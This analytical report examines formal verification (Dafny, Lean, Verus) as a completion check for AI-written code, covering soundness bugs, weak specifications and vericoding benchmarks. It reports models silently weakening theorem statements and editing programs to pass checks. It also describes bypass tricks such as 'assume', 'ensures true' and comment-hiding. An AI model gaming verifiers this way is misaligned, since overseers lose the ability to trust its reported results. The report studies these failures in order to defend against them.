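# Formal specifications as completion criteria for AI-written verified code

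## Specifications, proofs and the question of when a task is finished

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a program does what a precise statement requires, with a computer checking the proof. The proof covers every input the statement allows, whereas a test compares the program's result with the expected one for a single input. Tests can therefore miss bugs for years. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) gives the example of Shellshock, a security hole in the Unix shell Bash that went unnoticed for 25 years.

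Proofs have stayed rare because they take so much labour. The verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a verification researcher. Language models are reducing that labour. The same researcher had Claude Opus 4.6 write a 7,800-line proof about part of a compiler in roughly four days, whereas a comparable proof had taken several months by hand.

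If a model can write both a program and its proof, a person could give it a formal specification and leave it to work unsupervised. A proof checker could then determine whether the program meets the specification. This seems an unusually exact way to decide when an AI has finished a task. An example specification helps show how well this works.

### The largest element of a list

The job is to return the largest element of a non-empty list of integers. In Dafny, a programming language that comes with its own verifier (the program that checks whether code and proof together satisfy a specification), one can state the job like this:

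```
method Largest(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures m in s
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |s| ==> s[k] <= m
```

These four lines are a specification, a formal statement of what a program must do. The first line is the signature. The program takes a sequence `s` of integers and returns an integer `m`. The `requires` line is a precondition, something the program may assume about its input, here that the sequence's length is more than zero. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which must be true of the output. One requires the result to be in the sequence. The other requires the element at every position `k`, counting from zero, to be no larger than the result.

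Without the precondition the task would be impossible, since an empty list has no element to return. Without `m in s`, a program could return a number larger than everything in the list, and without the last line it could return the first element. Together, the two postconditions allow only one answer. Suppose m₁ and m₂ both satisfy them. Since m₁ is in the list, m₁ ≤ m₂, and since m₂ is in the list, m₂ ≤ m₁, so they are equal. Debian's *maximum.dfy*, an example file in that Linux distribution's Dafny package, includes this uniqueness claim as a lemma, and Dafny proves it without help from the programmer.

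Nothing in the specification tells anyone how to find the number. Here is a body that does it:

```
{
  m := s[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |s|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |s|
    invariant m in s
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> s[k] <= m
  {
    if s[i] > m { m := s[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The program goes through the list, keeping the largest element so far in `m`. The three `invariant` lines are part of the proof and have no effect when the program runs. Because the list can have any length, the verifier cannot check the loop pass by pass, so the programmer has to supply a statement that stays true throughout. The verifier then uses mathematical induction. According to Dafny's introductory guide, it proves that each invariant holds when the loop begins, and that if the invariant holds before a pass, it also holds afterwards.

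The last invariant claims that `m` is at least as large as each of the first `i` elements. This is true at the start, when `i` is 1 and `m` equals `s[0]`. Each pass through the loop preserves it. If `s[i]` is larger than `m`, the program replaces `m` with `s[i]`, which is also larger than every earlier element because none of them exceeded the old `m`. Otherwise, `m` is already at least as large as `s[i]` and stays the same. Either way, the claim now covers `i + 1` elements. When the loop ends, `i < |s|` is false, and together with the first invariant this means `i` equals the length of the list. The claim then covers the whole list, which is the last postcondition. Dafny also proves that `s[i]` never points outside the list and that the loop terminates, neither of which the specification mentions.

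Without the last invariant, the program still returns the right number on every list, but Dafny rejects it because after a loop the verifier can use only the invariants and the fact that the loop condition failed. The guide gives two main causes for a verification error: either the code conflicts with the specification, or the verifier could not prove something true. It can be difficult to tell which. Acceptance is therefore far more informative than rejection (the next section covers exactly what it implies), and this makes it hard to decide when to give up.

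### Solvers and kernels

Verifiers come in two families. Dafny belongs to the one that hands the reasoning to an SMT solver, an automatic logic solver that understands arithmetic as well as "and", "or" and "not". The lecture notes *Automated verification with SMT* lay out the steps. Dafny first works backwards from the postcondition to the weakest precondition, written WP(body, post): the least demanding condition on the input under which running the body guarantees the postcondition. For the single instruction `y := a + b` and the postcondition 25 ≤ y, that is 25 ≤ a + b. Then it asks the solver, a program named Z3, whether any values at all make this formula true:

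not (precondition ⇒ WP(body, postcondition))

If such values exist, the program violates its specification on them. If the solver shows that none exist, Dafny accepts the program. Sometimes the solver runs out of time, which leaves open whether the program is correct.

Timeouts can happen even on fast computers because some of the questions are undecidable, meaning that no procedure answers all of them. Dafny's documentation on verification performance identifies two difficult cases, arithmetic that multiplies variables together and statements with many "for all" and "there exists" clauses. On these the solver uses rules of thumb and often fails to reach an answer. Because the solver makes arbitrary choices as it searches, a program can also pass once and then fail after a small edit, a change of Dafny version or a move to another platform. Dafny has a command that detects this by repeating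 the verification with different random seeds. The documentation recommends keeping the variation in the solver's effort (its standard deviation divided by its mean) under 20%, and in its worked example one assertion about 32-bit numbers reaches 47%. "Dafny accepts the program" is therefore slightly underspecified as a completion criterion, and it would help to name the Dafny version and the resource limit too.

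*Verus* (2023) introduced the Verus verifier, which applies the same approach to Rust, a mainstream language for low-level systems code. Verus specifications also use `requires` and `ensures`, and programmers write both specifications and proofs in Rust.

Lean and Rocq (called Coq until 2025) belong to the other family. They require an explicit proof, and a small core program, the kernel, checks every step of it. People usually write tactics, which are commands such as "argue by induction on the list", and the tactics generate the detailed proof. According to Lean's reference manual, a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the system, because the proof must still pass the kernel, which does nothing except check proofs. The part that everyone has to trust therefore stays small however complicated the rest becomes, a design that Rocq's manual calls the de Bruijn criterion.

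The same job in Lean looks like this:

```
def largest (s : List Int) (h : s ≠ []) : Int := sorry

theorem largest_spec (s : List Int) (h : s ≠ []) :
    largest s h ∈ s ∧ ∀ x ∈ s, x ≤ largest s h := by sorry
```

In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder for something missing. The worker replaces the first `sorry` with a program and the second with a proof. Bursuc and colleagues point out that Lean keeps the program in a definition and the proof in a theorem, whereas Dafny and Verus interleave the two, with invariants placed among the instructions.

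An SMT solver fills in most of the small steps of a proof, which saves the proof writer a lot of work, and models have so far succeeded more often in Dafny than in Lean. But the solver has to search for those steps again each time it runs, with the instability just described, whereas a kernel only checks a proof that is already complete.

### Three jobs for a model

Asking a model to verify a program can mean quite different tasks. In the narrowest, the program already exists and the model supplies only the proof. *AutoVerus* (2024) presents a system that does this for Rust code. The system adds ghost code, which consists of annotations that Verus uses to build solver queries and can later erase to recover the original Rust. If a bug makes the program violate its specification, the task can't be completed, because no honest proof exists that the program meets the specification.

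Vericoding is the most important task here. Bursuc and colleagues introduced the term by contrast with "vibe coding", in which a model writes a program from a description in ordinary language. In vericoding, the model receives a specification and any definitions it refers to, and must return a program, a proof, and any auxiliary functions and lemmas the proof needs. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task in almost the same way but adds a description in ordinary language. The model has more freedom than it does when proving existing code. In the experiments of Bursuc and colleagues, it could rewrite the program between attempts to make the proof easier. This is legitimate because the specification defines the required result and leaves the method open, but it also means that a slow, simple program counts as a full solution.

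Zhao and colleagues ran into this directly. They wanted particular textbook algorithms, and a specification for sorting cannot tell bubble sort from merge sort, because both return a correctly sorted list. So they added a second language model to judge whether each verified program followed the description. An informal judge had to come back in for exactly the requirement that the formal statement left out. (One could write running time into a specification, at the price of a harder proof. Their specifications did not.)

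The remaining job is writing the specification. A person asks in English for "the biggest number in the list", and the model writes the `requires` and `ensures` lines. Some benchmarks include this job, among them the Lean collections CLEVER and VERINA. The verifier is of little use here. It can confirm that the lines are grammatical and that the types match, but to confirm that `m in s` is what the person wanted, it would need a formal statement of the request, which is what the model was asked to write. Lean's guide to validating proofs also distinguishes between whether a theorem has a valid proof and what its statement means.

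In practice, one model may turn the request into a specification, write a program, and prove that the program meets the specification, all in one session. If the verifier accepts the proof, this shows only that two of the model's own outputs agree with each other. Acceptance is much stronger evidence that the program does what was requested when a person wrote or at least read the specification.

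### Bounded services and checkable endings

AI safety researchers took an interest in tasks with clear limits well before models could write proofs. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that highly capable AI could be a large collection of services, each performing some task for a client, rather than an agent with long-range goals of its own. Such services are typically meant to produce "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Drexler adds in a later chapter that the usual objectives in system development limit purpose, scope of action, resources and permissible side effects.

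Drexler's argument is a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that almost any final goal gives a capable agent reason to preserve itself and gather resources, since both make success more likely. Drexler answers that this applies to goals of indefinite scope and duration. A system whose whole task is to translate one sentence gains nothing from having more computers next year, and any effort spent on getting them would be wasted. Training it under an objective that penalizes resource use and side effects will tend to remove such behaviour. Drexler claims that essentially all practical tasks either have such limits or could have them, though elsewhere in the report he leaves open which tasks fit the translation model.

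Formal specifications play almost no part in Drexler's account of bounded tasks. His leading example is machine translation, and he states explicitly that nobody developing a translation system ever writes down a formal definition of translation. The limits come from the training data, the objective and the allotted resources. A task can therefore be "bounded" in Drexler's sense even if nobody can check whether the work is complete. A translation task ends when the system outputs the text, whether the text is good or bad. Drexler mentions theorem-proving systems as one of several kinds of intelligent system that are not goal-seeking agents, but the argument does not depend on the existence of an exact check.

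The search for a proof, by contrast, has a precise completion criterion but no natural point at which to give up. Church and Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it is provable. After a system has searched for a week without success, there may be no way to tell whether another week would help. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky remarking that even the narrow goal of playing the best possible chess could justify turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. The instruction "keep going until the verifier accepts" is somewhat similar, because more computing power would nearly always improve the odds of finding a proof.

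A cap on attempts easily removes this problem, and it is fair to say that nobody runs a model without one. But the cap comes from whoever set up the work, not from the specification.

The question, then, is whether vericoding really is the clearest case of AI work that is bounded and whose completion can be checked. A bounded task, from here on, is one whose scope, time and resources have limits set in advance. A completion criterion is a rule, fixed before the work starts, that decides whether the work is finished. For a task to count as both bounded and checkable, five conditions should hold:

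1. Somebody fixes the criterion in advance, and the worker cannot change it.
2. The check does not rely on the worker's own report.
3. The check costs less than the work.
4. There is a rule for stopping when the work does not succeed.
5. There are limits on the resources the worker may use and on its effects outside the task.

In Dafny, the specification sits in the same file as the program, so a model that can edit the file can change the criterion its code is supposed to meet. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem's statement to make it easier to prove. Lean's guide addresses this by having the person who wants the proof write the statement in a separate trusted file. A tool named comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment), replays it through the kernel, and confirms that the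 statement proved is the one in the trusted file. The check does not depend on what the model claims about its proof. If the person made a mistake in the trusted file, though, comparator will still require the proof to match it.

Checking a vericoded program takes little machine time. In the sample output for an arithmetic example in Dafny's documentation, each group of assertions took less than a fifth of a second to check. The human time needed is less certain, because somebody has to read the specification and decide whether it describes the right job. That takes a minute for `Largest`. For a verified compiler, the reader can skip tens of thousands of lines of proof but still has to understand the formal definitions of two languages.

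The published experiments stop after a fixed number of tries. Bursuc and colleagues gave each model five attempts per task, and ten on a harder set about arithmetic with very large numbers. Zhao and colleagues allowed most models 15 rounds of repair. These limits keep the work bounded, but a failure within them does not show that the model couldn't solve the task with more tries. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the pass rate of Google's Gemini 3 Flash in Dafny nearly tripled between the first round and the last, so many solvable tasks would have counted as failures under a lower limit.

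The postconditions of `Largest` also constrain only the returned integer. They don't restrict how much computing the model uses, which files it touches or whether it goes online while producing the program. Submitting a proof can itself have effects, because Lean tactics are programs. According to Lean's guide, they can perform arbitrary actions when they run, so merely building a malicious library may compromise the machine and make any later check on it meaningless. For this reason, comparator builds inside a sandbox, and the person who runs the check has to trust that sandbox as well as the kernel.

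## What a verifier's acceptance proves and leaves open

Suppose a model returns a program and a proof for `Largest`, and the verifier accepts them. The step from that message to the conclusion that the program meets the agreed specification rests on three premises:

1. The verifier is sound, meaning that it never accepts a false claim.
2. The proof assumes nothing that the worker should have proved.
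3. The specification that the verifier checked is the one agreed beforehand.

The person who asked for the program usually cares about something further, namely whether it does what they wanted. That takes another premise:

4. The specification matches what its users want.

When one of these premises fails, the verifier still prints its success message, so the work looks done when it isn't. If the cause is a verifier bug, the verifier's developers need to fix it. A proof bypass is a proof that assumes what it should have proved, and searching for assumptions can find it. In specification weakening, someone has replaced the agreed specification with an easier one, and comparing it with a trusted copy reveals the change. A weak specification was too permissive from the start, so there is no better copy to compare it with.

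A single line can bypass a proof. In Dafny, the program can set `m` to `s[0]` and then `assume` that no element exceeds `m`. Dafny accepts the assumption without proof, and the last postcondition follows from it. Declaring a new axiom has the same effect in Lean.

According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, Lean's comparator tool checks that the theorem matches the one in a trusted file, runs the kernel, and confirms that the proof uses only axioms from a permitted list. The documentation lists the kernel's correctness as an assumption. In the Zulip Chat Archive, a record of discussions among Lean users, one participant warned that people could easily make the mistake of generating the trusted file automatically from an AI's output.

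### Bugs in the verifier

Soundness bugs are rare, but Lean's kernel had two in one month. The Lean Language Reference's release note *Lean 4.32.1* (22 July 2026) describes a bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, from which every other statement can be proved. The attack worked only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect comparator, which keeps the two in separate processes.

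Comparator was vulnerable to the next bug, a fault in how the kernel handled certain nested data types. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. It contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it because of this fault. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix within an hour, according to their account, quoted by skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

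One defence is to run a second, independently written kernel, since two programs are unlikely to share a bug. The checker nanoda, for example, did not have this bug. But a single proof can exploit one bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in the other checker, as The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains. Kumar demonstrated this with a fault in nanoda that its developers had only just fixed. The weak point can also lie outside the kernel, as Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows with a bogus proof that Lean displayed as checked.

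*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reimplements Lean's proof-checking kernel in Lean to prove properties of it. The work uncovered a soundness bug and has produced correctness proofs for parts of the kernel. A complete, unconditional proof is impossible because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own soundness. Carneiro also found an error in an earlier pen-and-paper proof about Lean's theory and had to downgrade several theorems to conjectures, although the soundness result still holds.

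Trust in a kernel therefore depends partly on its track record, as with other software. Bugs like Kumar's matter more for AI-written proofs than for human ones, because a model that searches for anything the verifier will accept is more likely to find one than a person writing an honest proof, who is unlikely to hit one by accident.

### Weakening the largest-element specification

On the list [5, 3, 7], only 7 satisfies both postconditions of `Largest`. Deleting postconditions lets in other results:

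| Postconditions kept | Results allowed for [5, 3, 7] | A wrong program that now meets the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | None |
| Only `m in s` | 3, 5, 7 | Return the first element |
| Only "no element exceeds `m`" | 7, 8, 9 and every larger integer | Return the largest element plus one |
| Neither | Every integer | Return 0 |

The correct program appears in none of the wrong answers, but it still passes in every row. This is why a verifier gives no warning about weakening. Write pre and post for the original conditions, and pre′ and post′ for the new ones. Every program that meets the original specification also meets the new one if

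pre′ ⇒ pre, and (pre′ and post) ⇒ post′.

Deleting a postcondition satisfies both parts, and so does adding a precondition, though that may look like making the specification stricter. With `requires |s| == 1`, a program can return `s[0]` and satisfy both postconditions, because it no longer has to handle [5, 3, 7].

The weakest possible postcondition is `ensures true`. It has the same effect as deleting both lines, since "true" holds whatever the program returns. For a body that finishes without an error, the weakest precondition WP(body, true) is true, so the solver finds no counterexample and the program `m := 0` passes. Dafny still checks that the program terminates and never reads outside the list.

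`requires false` removes even those checks. No input satisfies `false`, and an implication with a false left side is always true, so Dafny will accept `m := s[1000000]` or any other body it can parse. This is easy to notice in a larger verified program, because Dafny must prove `false` before each call to the method. With `ensures true`, the problem appears only when a caller needs some fact about the result. When nothing else calls the program, as in most small benchmark tasks, neither problem is exposed this way.

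A weak specification has the same logic as a weakened one, but nobody has tampered with it. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, gives the example of a program that should factor a number C. The specification asks for numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the programmer expects 2 and 7, and the verified program returns 1 and 14. Forbidding 1 as an answer still allows −1 and −14. One could require both factors to lie strictly between 1 and C, but then no answer exists when C is 13, and the specification needs a precondition that C is not prime. Even a one-line job can take several attempts to specify. (Audits described later in this report measure how often published specifications are weak.)

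### Proof, refutation and exhausted budget

If a specification is too strong, as in the version that fails on 13, a worker could search forever. Success is much easier to recognise than this kind of failure. A proof is finite, and a computer can check it step by step without knowing how anybody found it, so the worker may guess, or hallucinate most of the time.

No equally general check can show that a specification is impossible to meet. Suppose an algorithm could take any specification and either return a program that meets it or report that none exists. It could then take a specification whose only postcondition is "machine M eventually halts", where M is a particular computer program. This postcondition does not mention the output, so if M halts, a program that returns 0 meets the specification, and if M never halts, no program does. The algorithm would thus decide whether any given program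 halts, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

Many impossible specifications are still easy to expose. If someone deletes `requires |s| > 0` from `Largest`, the empty list becomes a legal input, and no integer is in the empty list. In general, one can refute a specification by proving that

there is an input x such that pre(x) holds and post(x, y) fails for every output y.

A verifier can also check a proof that no program satisfies the specification. Such a proof is a useful way for the work to end, because it shows the person who wrote the specification that it needs to change. Vero, a benchmark covered in a later section, lets models refute a specification this way. But a refutation can't expose a weak specification, because a specification that accepts too much is easy to satisfy.

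An attempt can end with a proof, a refutation, or an exhausted budget. Running out of budget reveals little about the specification. A larger budget often helps, but not always, because every consistent proof system of this strength has statements it can neither prove nor refute, and a postcondition can contain such a statement.

Lean's kernel may never finish checking a proof, even a complete one. It checks a proof by checking that an expression has a certain type, which sometimes requires working out whether two expressions are equal by definition. Carneiro gives a short example, adapted from Coquand and Abel, on which that calculation never ends. Type checking in Lean is therefore undecidable, "but for the 'wrong' reasons", as Carneiro (2025) put it in a forum discussion. The example depends on an odd interaction among several features of Lean's logic.

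In practice, the kernel has timeouts and depth limits. Lean4Lean stops after 1,000 nested calls to its main functions, which is enough to check all of Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean. These limits can make a kernel reject a valid proof, but they don't cause it to accept an invalid one. The undecidability makes almost no difference for ordinary proofs.

### The case for stopping at a proof

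In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. The main obstacle has been cost. The proof of seL4 took half a person-day for each line of code, and for most software the bugs cost less than that. If models write the proofs, verification could become worth its cost for more software.

Kleppmann considers proof writing one of the best uses for language models because their hallucinations do no damage. The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the agent has to try again. People could then stop reading AI-written code, just as they don't read the machine code that a compiler produces. This is a strong argument for proof as a stopping rule. (A later section looks at experiments that compare proofs with tests.)

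The argument also relies on the claim that the checker is small and itself verified, so that getting an invalid proof past it is "virtually impossible". Less than eight months after that claim was made, Lean's kernel accepted Kumar's invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and the verification of that kernel is still incomplete. I would not give this too much weight, since the fix was fast and anyone can recheck old proofs with the new version, but users with a lot at stake should run more than one kernel and keep them up to date.

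The other claim is that writing a specification is far easier than writing a proof by hand. This is generally true, but it matters less once nobody writes proofs by hand. Most of the remaining human work then goes into the specification, as Kleppmann acknowledges. He suggests that AI agents could help there too, by translating between formal and ordinary language, and calls the danger of losing subtleties manageable, but this is the step where a verifier helps least.

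### Three older objections

Computer scientists and philosophers argued about the value of program proofs long before language models could write them. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argues that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process in which they explain the proof to colleagues, referees read it, other people reuse and generalize it, and errors come to light. It claims that nobody would do this for the long and tedious proof of a program. The paper imagines a programmer who gives a verifier 300 lines of code and comes back hours later to a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer still doesn't know how reliable or safe the program is, or what happens when it exceeds its limits.

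They also predicted that the message would never appear for real programs. The verified operating system kernel and C compiler that Kleppmann mentions show that this was wrong. They were right that nobody would read the proofs, but a proof checker's kernel can check every step, and people can scrutinize that kernel and the specification instead. Leslie Lamport, who answered the paper in a *Letter to the Editor*, later said that its observations were excellent but its conclusions were wrong. In Lamport's view, it presented a false choice between sensible engineering without verification and the most naive hopes for verification.

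Their remarks about specifications have held up better. A requirement starts out informal and a program is formal, so somebody must make an informal step between them. They add that proving a program matches its specification is valuable only if the two were derived independently. Vericoding meets this condition when a person settles the specification before the AI writes the program.

De Millo and colleagues also point out that specifications for real systems can be as long as the systems themselves and change daily. The French National Railroad's payroll, for example, used more than 3,000 pay rates. Models can now redo a proof after each change, which removes much of the labour that worried the critics, but people still have to reread the specification.

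Smith argues that a "proof of correctness" shows only that two formal descriptions agree, not that the specification fits the world, and proposes the name "relative consistency" instead. In October 1960 an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack because its radar had picked up the rising moon. The designers had not thought of the moon, so a specification based on their model would have omitted it too, and proving that the system met that specification would not have prevented the false alarm. Similarly, a contract for a refrigerator might fix its temperature, volume and power consumption without forbidding it to fling projectiles when someone opens the door, but human suppliers fill such gaps with common sense.

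*Engineering and Software Engineering* quotes one possible reply from Edsger Dijkstra, who saw the specification as a "firewall" between two concerns. The "pleasantness problem" is whether people would like a machine that meets the specification, and the "correctness problem" is how to build one. Verification addresses only the correctness problem. This seems to me a fair defence of verification, but it doesn't refute Smith's main point, because the person waiting for the program needs both problems solved.

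The safety researcher Nancy Leveson, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, says that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If this is right, proofs address a small part of the danger in systems such as aircraft and missile defences, which are much harder to specify than a function that sorts a list.

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that a complete guarantee of a program's performance is impossible even in theory. His reasoning was that proofs can cover an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, and knowledge of physical processes always carries some uncertainty. The article caused an uproar, and one letter in reply, *Editorial Process Verification*, protested that program verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee.

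Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a much shorter refutation of the claim that nobody can verify any program. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", a one-step proof shows that a program meets it. The refutation works, but it relies on the kind of specification that gives users no information about the program.

Barwise gives the most helpful answer to Fetzer in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a review of the dispute. He treats verification as applied mathematics. A theorem about a program is a theorem about a mathematical model of the computer, and it carries over to the real machine as far as the model fits. Engineers rely on the same kind of reasoning when they calculate the load on a bridge. Computers are among the easier things to model because people designed them.

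Fetzer's distinction still helps identify what must be trusted. Even a sound verifier only proves things about its model of the program. The compiler, runtime software and hardware all belong to the trusted base, which is everything a proof relies on without proving it. *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a post that bumbledraven shared on Hacker News, describes two faults in a program with a Lean proof. One could let an attacker stop the program from working, and no specification covered it, which is Smith's problem. The other is closer to Fetzer's because it was a memory error in Lean's own runtime, which the proof assumed to be correct.

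### Formal mathematics as a cleaner case

Smith noted that mathematics largely escapes the gap between model and world because its subject matter is already abstract. Computational Complexity (2021), a blog about theoretical computer science, observes that it is clear what one wants to prove for most mathematical statements, but difficult even to state it carefully for a program. Formal mathematics should therefore be a good place to look for AI work that is bounded and has a checkable end.

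In 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, and Anthropic's model Claude wrote a version in Lean. Claude took 11 days, and the Lean proof came to 13 million lines, over five times the size of Mathlib.

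The completion criterion was excellent because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the theorem, short enough for a mathematician to read in a minute. Comparator confirmed that Claude had proved that statement, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Nobody had to rely on Claude's own claim to have proved it. Such claims have often been wrong in this field. A prize for proving the theorem, announced in 1908, drew 621 incorrect attempts within a year. Wiles's first version, presented in 1993, had a serious gap that took a year to repair.

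Checking also took far less work than finding the proof, which used about six billion output tokens from dozens of Claude agents. The Riemann hypothesis gives an idea of how long checking takes. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that a researcher at Anthropic announced a proof of it in November 2026, in roughly 17 million lines of Lean, and that the organisation that develops Lean declared full confidence in the proof the next day. People had taken months to check Wiles's 129-page proof.

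The theorem, though, contains no limit on tokens, agents or days, and no condition for giving up. Anthropic reports that several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The effort succeeded after the researchers moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of which theorems depend on which. A person also occasionally told the agents what to prove next. People made these decisions about how to continue, as they would in a software project.

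Some theorems are harder to state formally. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) notes that a team of expert mathematicians needed a month just to translate the statement of one key theorem into Lean for the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalize a recent result by Peter Scholze. Software also varies in how hard it is to specify, and `Largest`, like Fermat's Last Theorem, is easier to specify than a railway payroll.

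Wiles had already proved Fermat's Last Theorem, so the researchers could be confident that a formal proof existed and that more effort might find it. When an attempt failed, they could change methods without doubting that the goal was achievable. People who write a new software specification often have to choose a budget without knowing whether any program can meet the specification.

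## Benchmarks on single functions

Models' results on similar tasks are the best guide to the budget a new specification will need. Since 2023, researchers have collected thousands of small specifications, most for a single function, and counted how many a model can satisfy in a fixed number of attempts.

### Generate, verify, repair

The test procedure of Bursuc and colleagues is typical. Each task is a file with holes where the program, the proof and any helper lemmas should go. The test then runs in a loop:

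1. A script sends the file to the model, which returns one block of text for each hole.
2. The script searches the blocks for forbidden constructs, such as `sorry` in Lean or `assume(false)` in Verus.
3. It inserts the blocks into its own copy of the file and runs the verifier.
4. If the blocks pass both checks, the task counts as solved. Otherwise the script sends the model the error messages and asks for another attempt.
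5. After five attempts, or ten on BigNum (the set about arithmetic with very large numbers), the script records a failure.

Because the model only supplies text for the holes, it can't replace a postcondition with `ensures true`. This is much safer than asking the model to leave the specification alone, but it isn't completely secure. Bursuc and colleagues anticipated that a model might open a comment in one block and close it in a later one, hiding the specification lines in between from the verifier. No model tried this. A more ordinary problem is a specification that gives away the answer, for example by defining the largest element with a function that computes it, which the program could then call. In Dafny and Verus, the researchers partly prevented this by making such functions ghost code, which a running program can't call.

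*P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the freedom to rewrite the program between attempts can matter, using the same task as `Largest` in Lean. One recursive program returns the only element of a one-element list, and for a longer list returns the larger of the first element and the largest of the rest. The proof has the same two cases, and in the second, induction supplies exactly the fact needed about the rest of the list.

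The other program is shorter. It uses a library function, a fold, to go through the list while keeping the largest element so far as a running value. Induction on the original postconditions now gets stuck, because the running value need not belong to the part of the list that remains. The model has to come up with a more general claim, about every starting value a and every list ys:

fold(max, a, ys) ∈ a :: ys, and z ≤ fold(max, a, ys) for every z ∈ a :: ys,

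where a :: ys is the list ys with a added at the front. Nothing in the specification hints at this claim. A model that started with the fold can either discover it or throw the program away and switch to recursion, and the specification allows both. Li and colleagues had models sketch the program and the proof together before writing either. Across three benchmarks and four models, this solved 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points more tasks than the better of two simpler set-ups.

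### Dafny scores since 2024

The earliest collections were small. Clover had 66 textbook programs, and Misu and colleagues used GPT-4 to translate 153 basic Python exercises into Dafny. Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues (2024) worried that such translations might leave out problems too hard for GPT-4 to verify, so in *DafnyBench* they added programs published on GitHub, for a total of 782.

DafnyBench is easier than vericoding because the model gets a finished program along with the specification. The researchers deleted the `invariant` and `assert` lines, and the model had ten attempts to put back enough of them for Dafny to accept the file. Claude 3 Opus did best, succeeding on 68% of the programs, but Dafny verified 26.9% of the stripped programs with nothing put back. If Claude 3 Opus also succeeded on all of those, it solved about 56% of the rest.

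In 2025 Bursuc and colleagues ran newer models on the same 782 programs. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 89% of them, and on about 85% of those that needed help. For almost 97% of the programs, at least one model succeeded. According to Tan, the rerun kept the original prompts and scoring rules, so the rise doesn't come from an easier test.

Part of the rise may still be spurious. Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026), in *DafnyPro*, point out that the original checks protected the specification but did not reliably stop models from changing the program. In their example, a model changed the line `b := a + 1` to `b := a`, which let the file pass without correct annotations for the original code. They also found that 70 of the 782 files did not compile because the script that removed the annotations had damaged them. If Bursuc and colleagues used the files as released, at least 45 of the damaged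 files must have passed Dafny after a model edited them, which means that models repaired files they were only meant to annotate.

Banerjee and colleagues fixed the damaged files and wrote a stricter check, which strips the annotations from the model's answer and compares the rest with the original program. Under this check, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 86% with help from a short list of proof hints.

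*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score for a single system. The system verified 725 of the 782 programs (92.7%) using Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had up to 20 attempts and kept notes on its earlier errors. The model verified 68.5% on its first attempt, almost exactly what Claude 3 Opus reached in ten attempts two years earlier. Most of the remaining progress came from repair, mainly in the first five rounds.

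Because AxDafny's model returns a whole file, the system has to check it for tampering. It confirms that every original `requires` and `ensures` clause is still there and rejects constructs such as `assume`. A second language model then checks for subtler tampering, such as redefining a term in the specification so that it is always true. The fill-in-the-holes design needs less of this checking.

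### Vericoding in three languages

The benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues is much larger, with 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Language models translated many of these from Python or from another of the three languages. The success rates cover only tasks that passed quality checks, and for Lean they also exclude a set of about 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications.

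| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models | At least one of nine, BigNum only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% | 48.4% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.2% | 4.8% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% | 12.9% |

The researchers' headline figures count a task as solved if at least one of nine models solved it. The verifier automatically identifies which answer is right, so a user who ran all nine models would get an accepted program for about 82% of the Dafny tasks, though some would take dozens of attempts. On many other tests, such a figure would overstate the models' usefulness because somebody would still have to work out which of the nine answers was right.

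Bursuc and colleagues offer possible explanations for Dafny's large lead but did not test them. Dafny's integers have no size limit, whereas Verus programs use Rust's fixed-size integers, which must be proved never to overflow. Verus is also newer, so models have had less of it in their training data. For Lean, they suspect that models have trained mostly on mathematical theorems rather than programs. A person writing a Lean proof can also see what remains to be proved after every step, whereas the models were given this information only five times per task.

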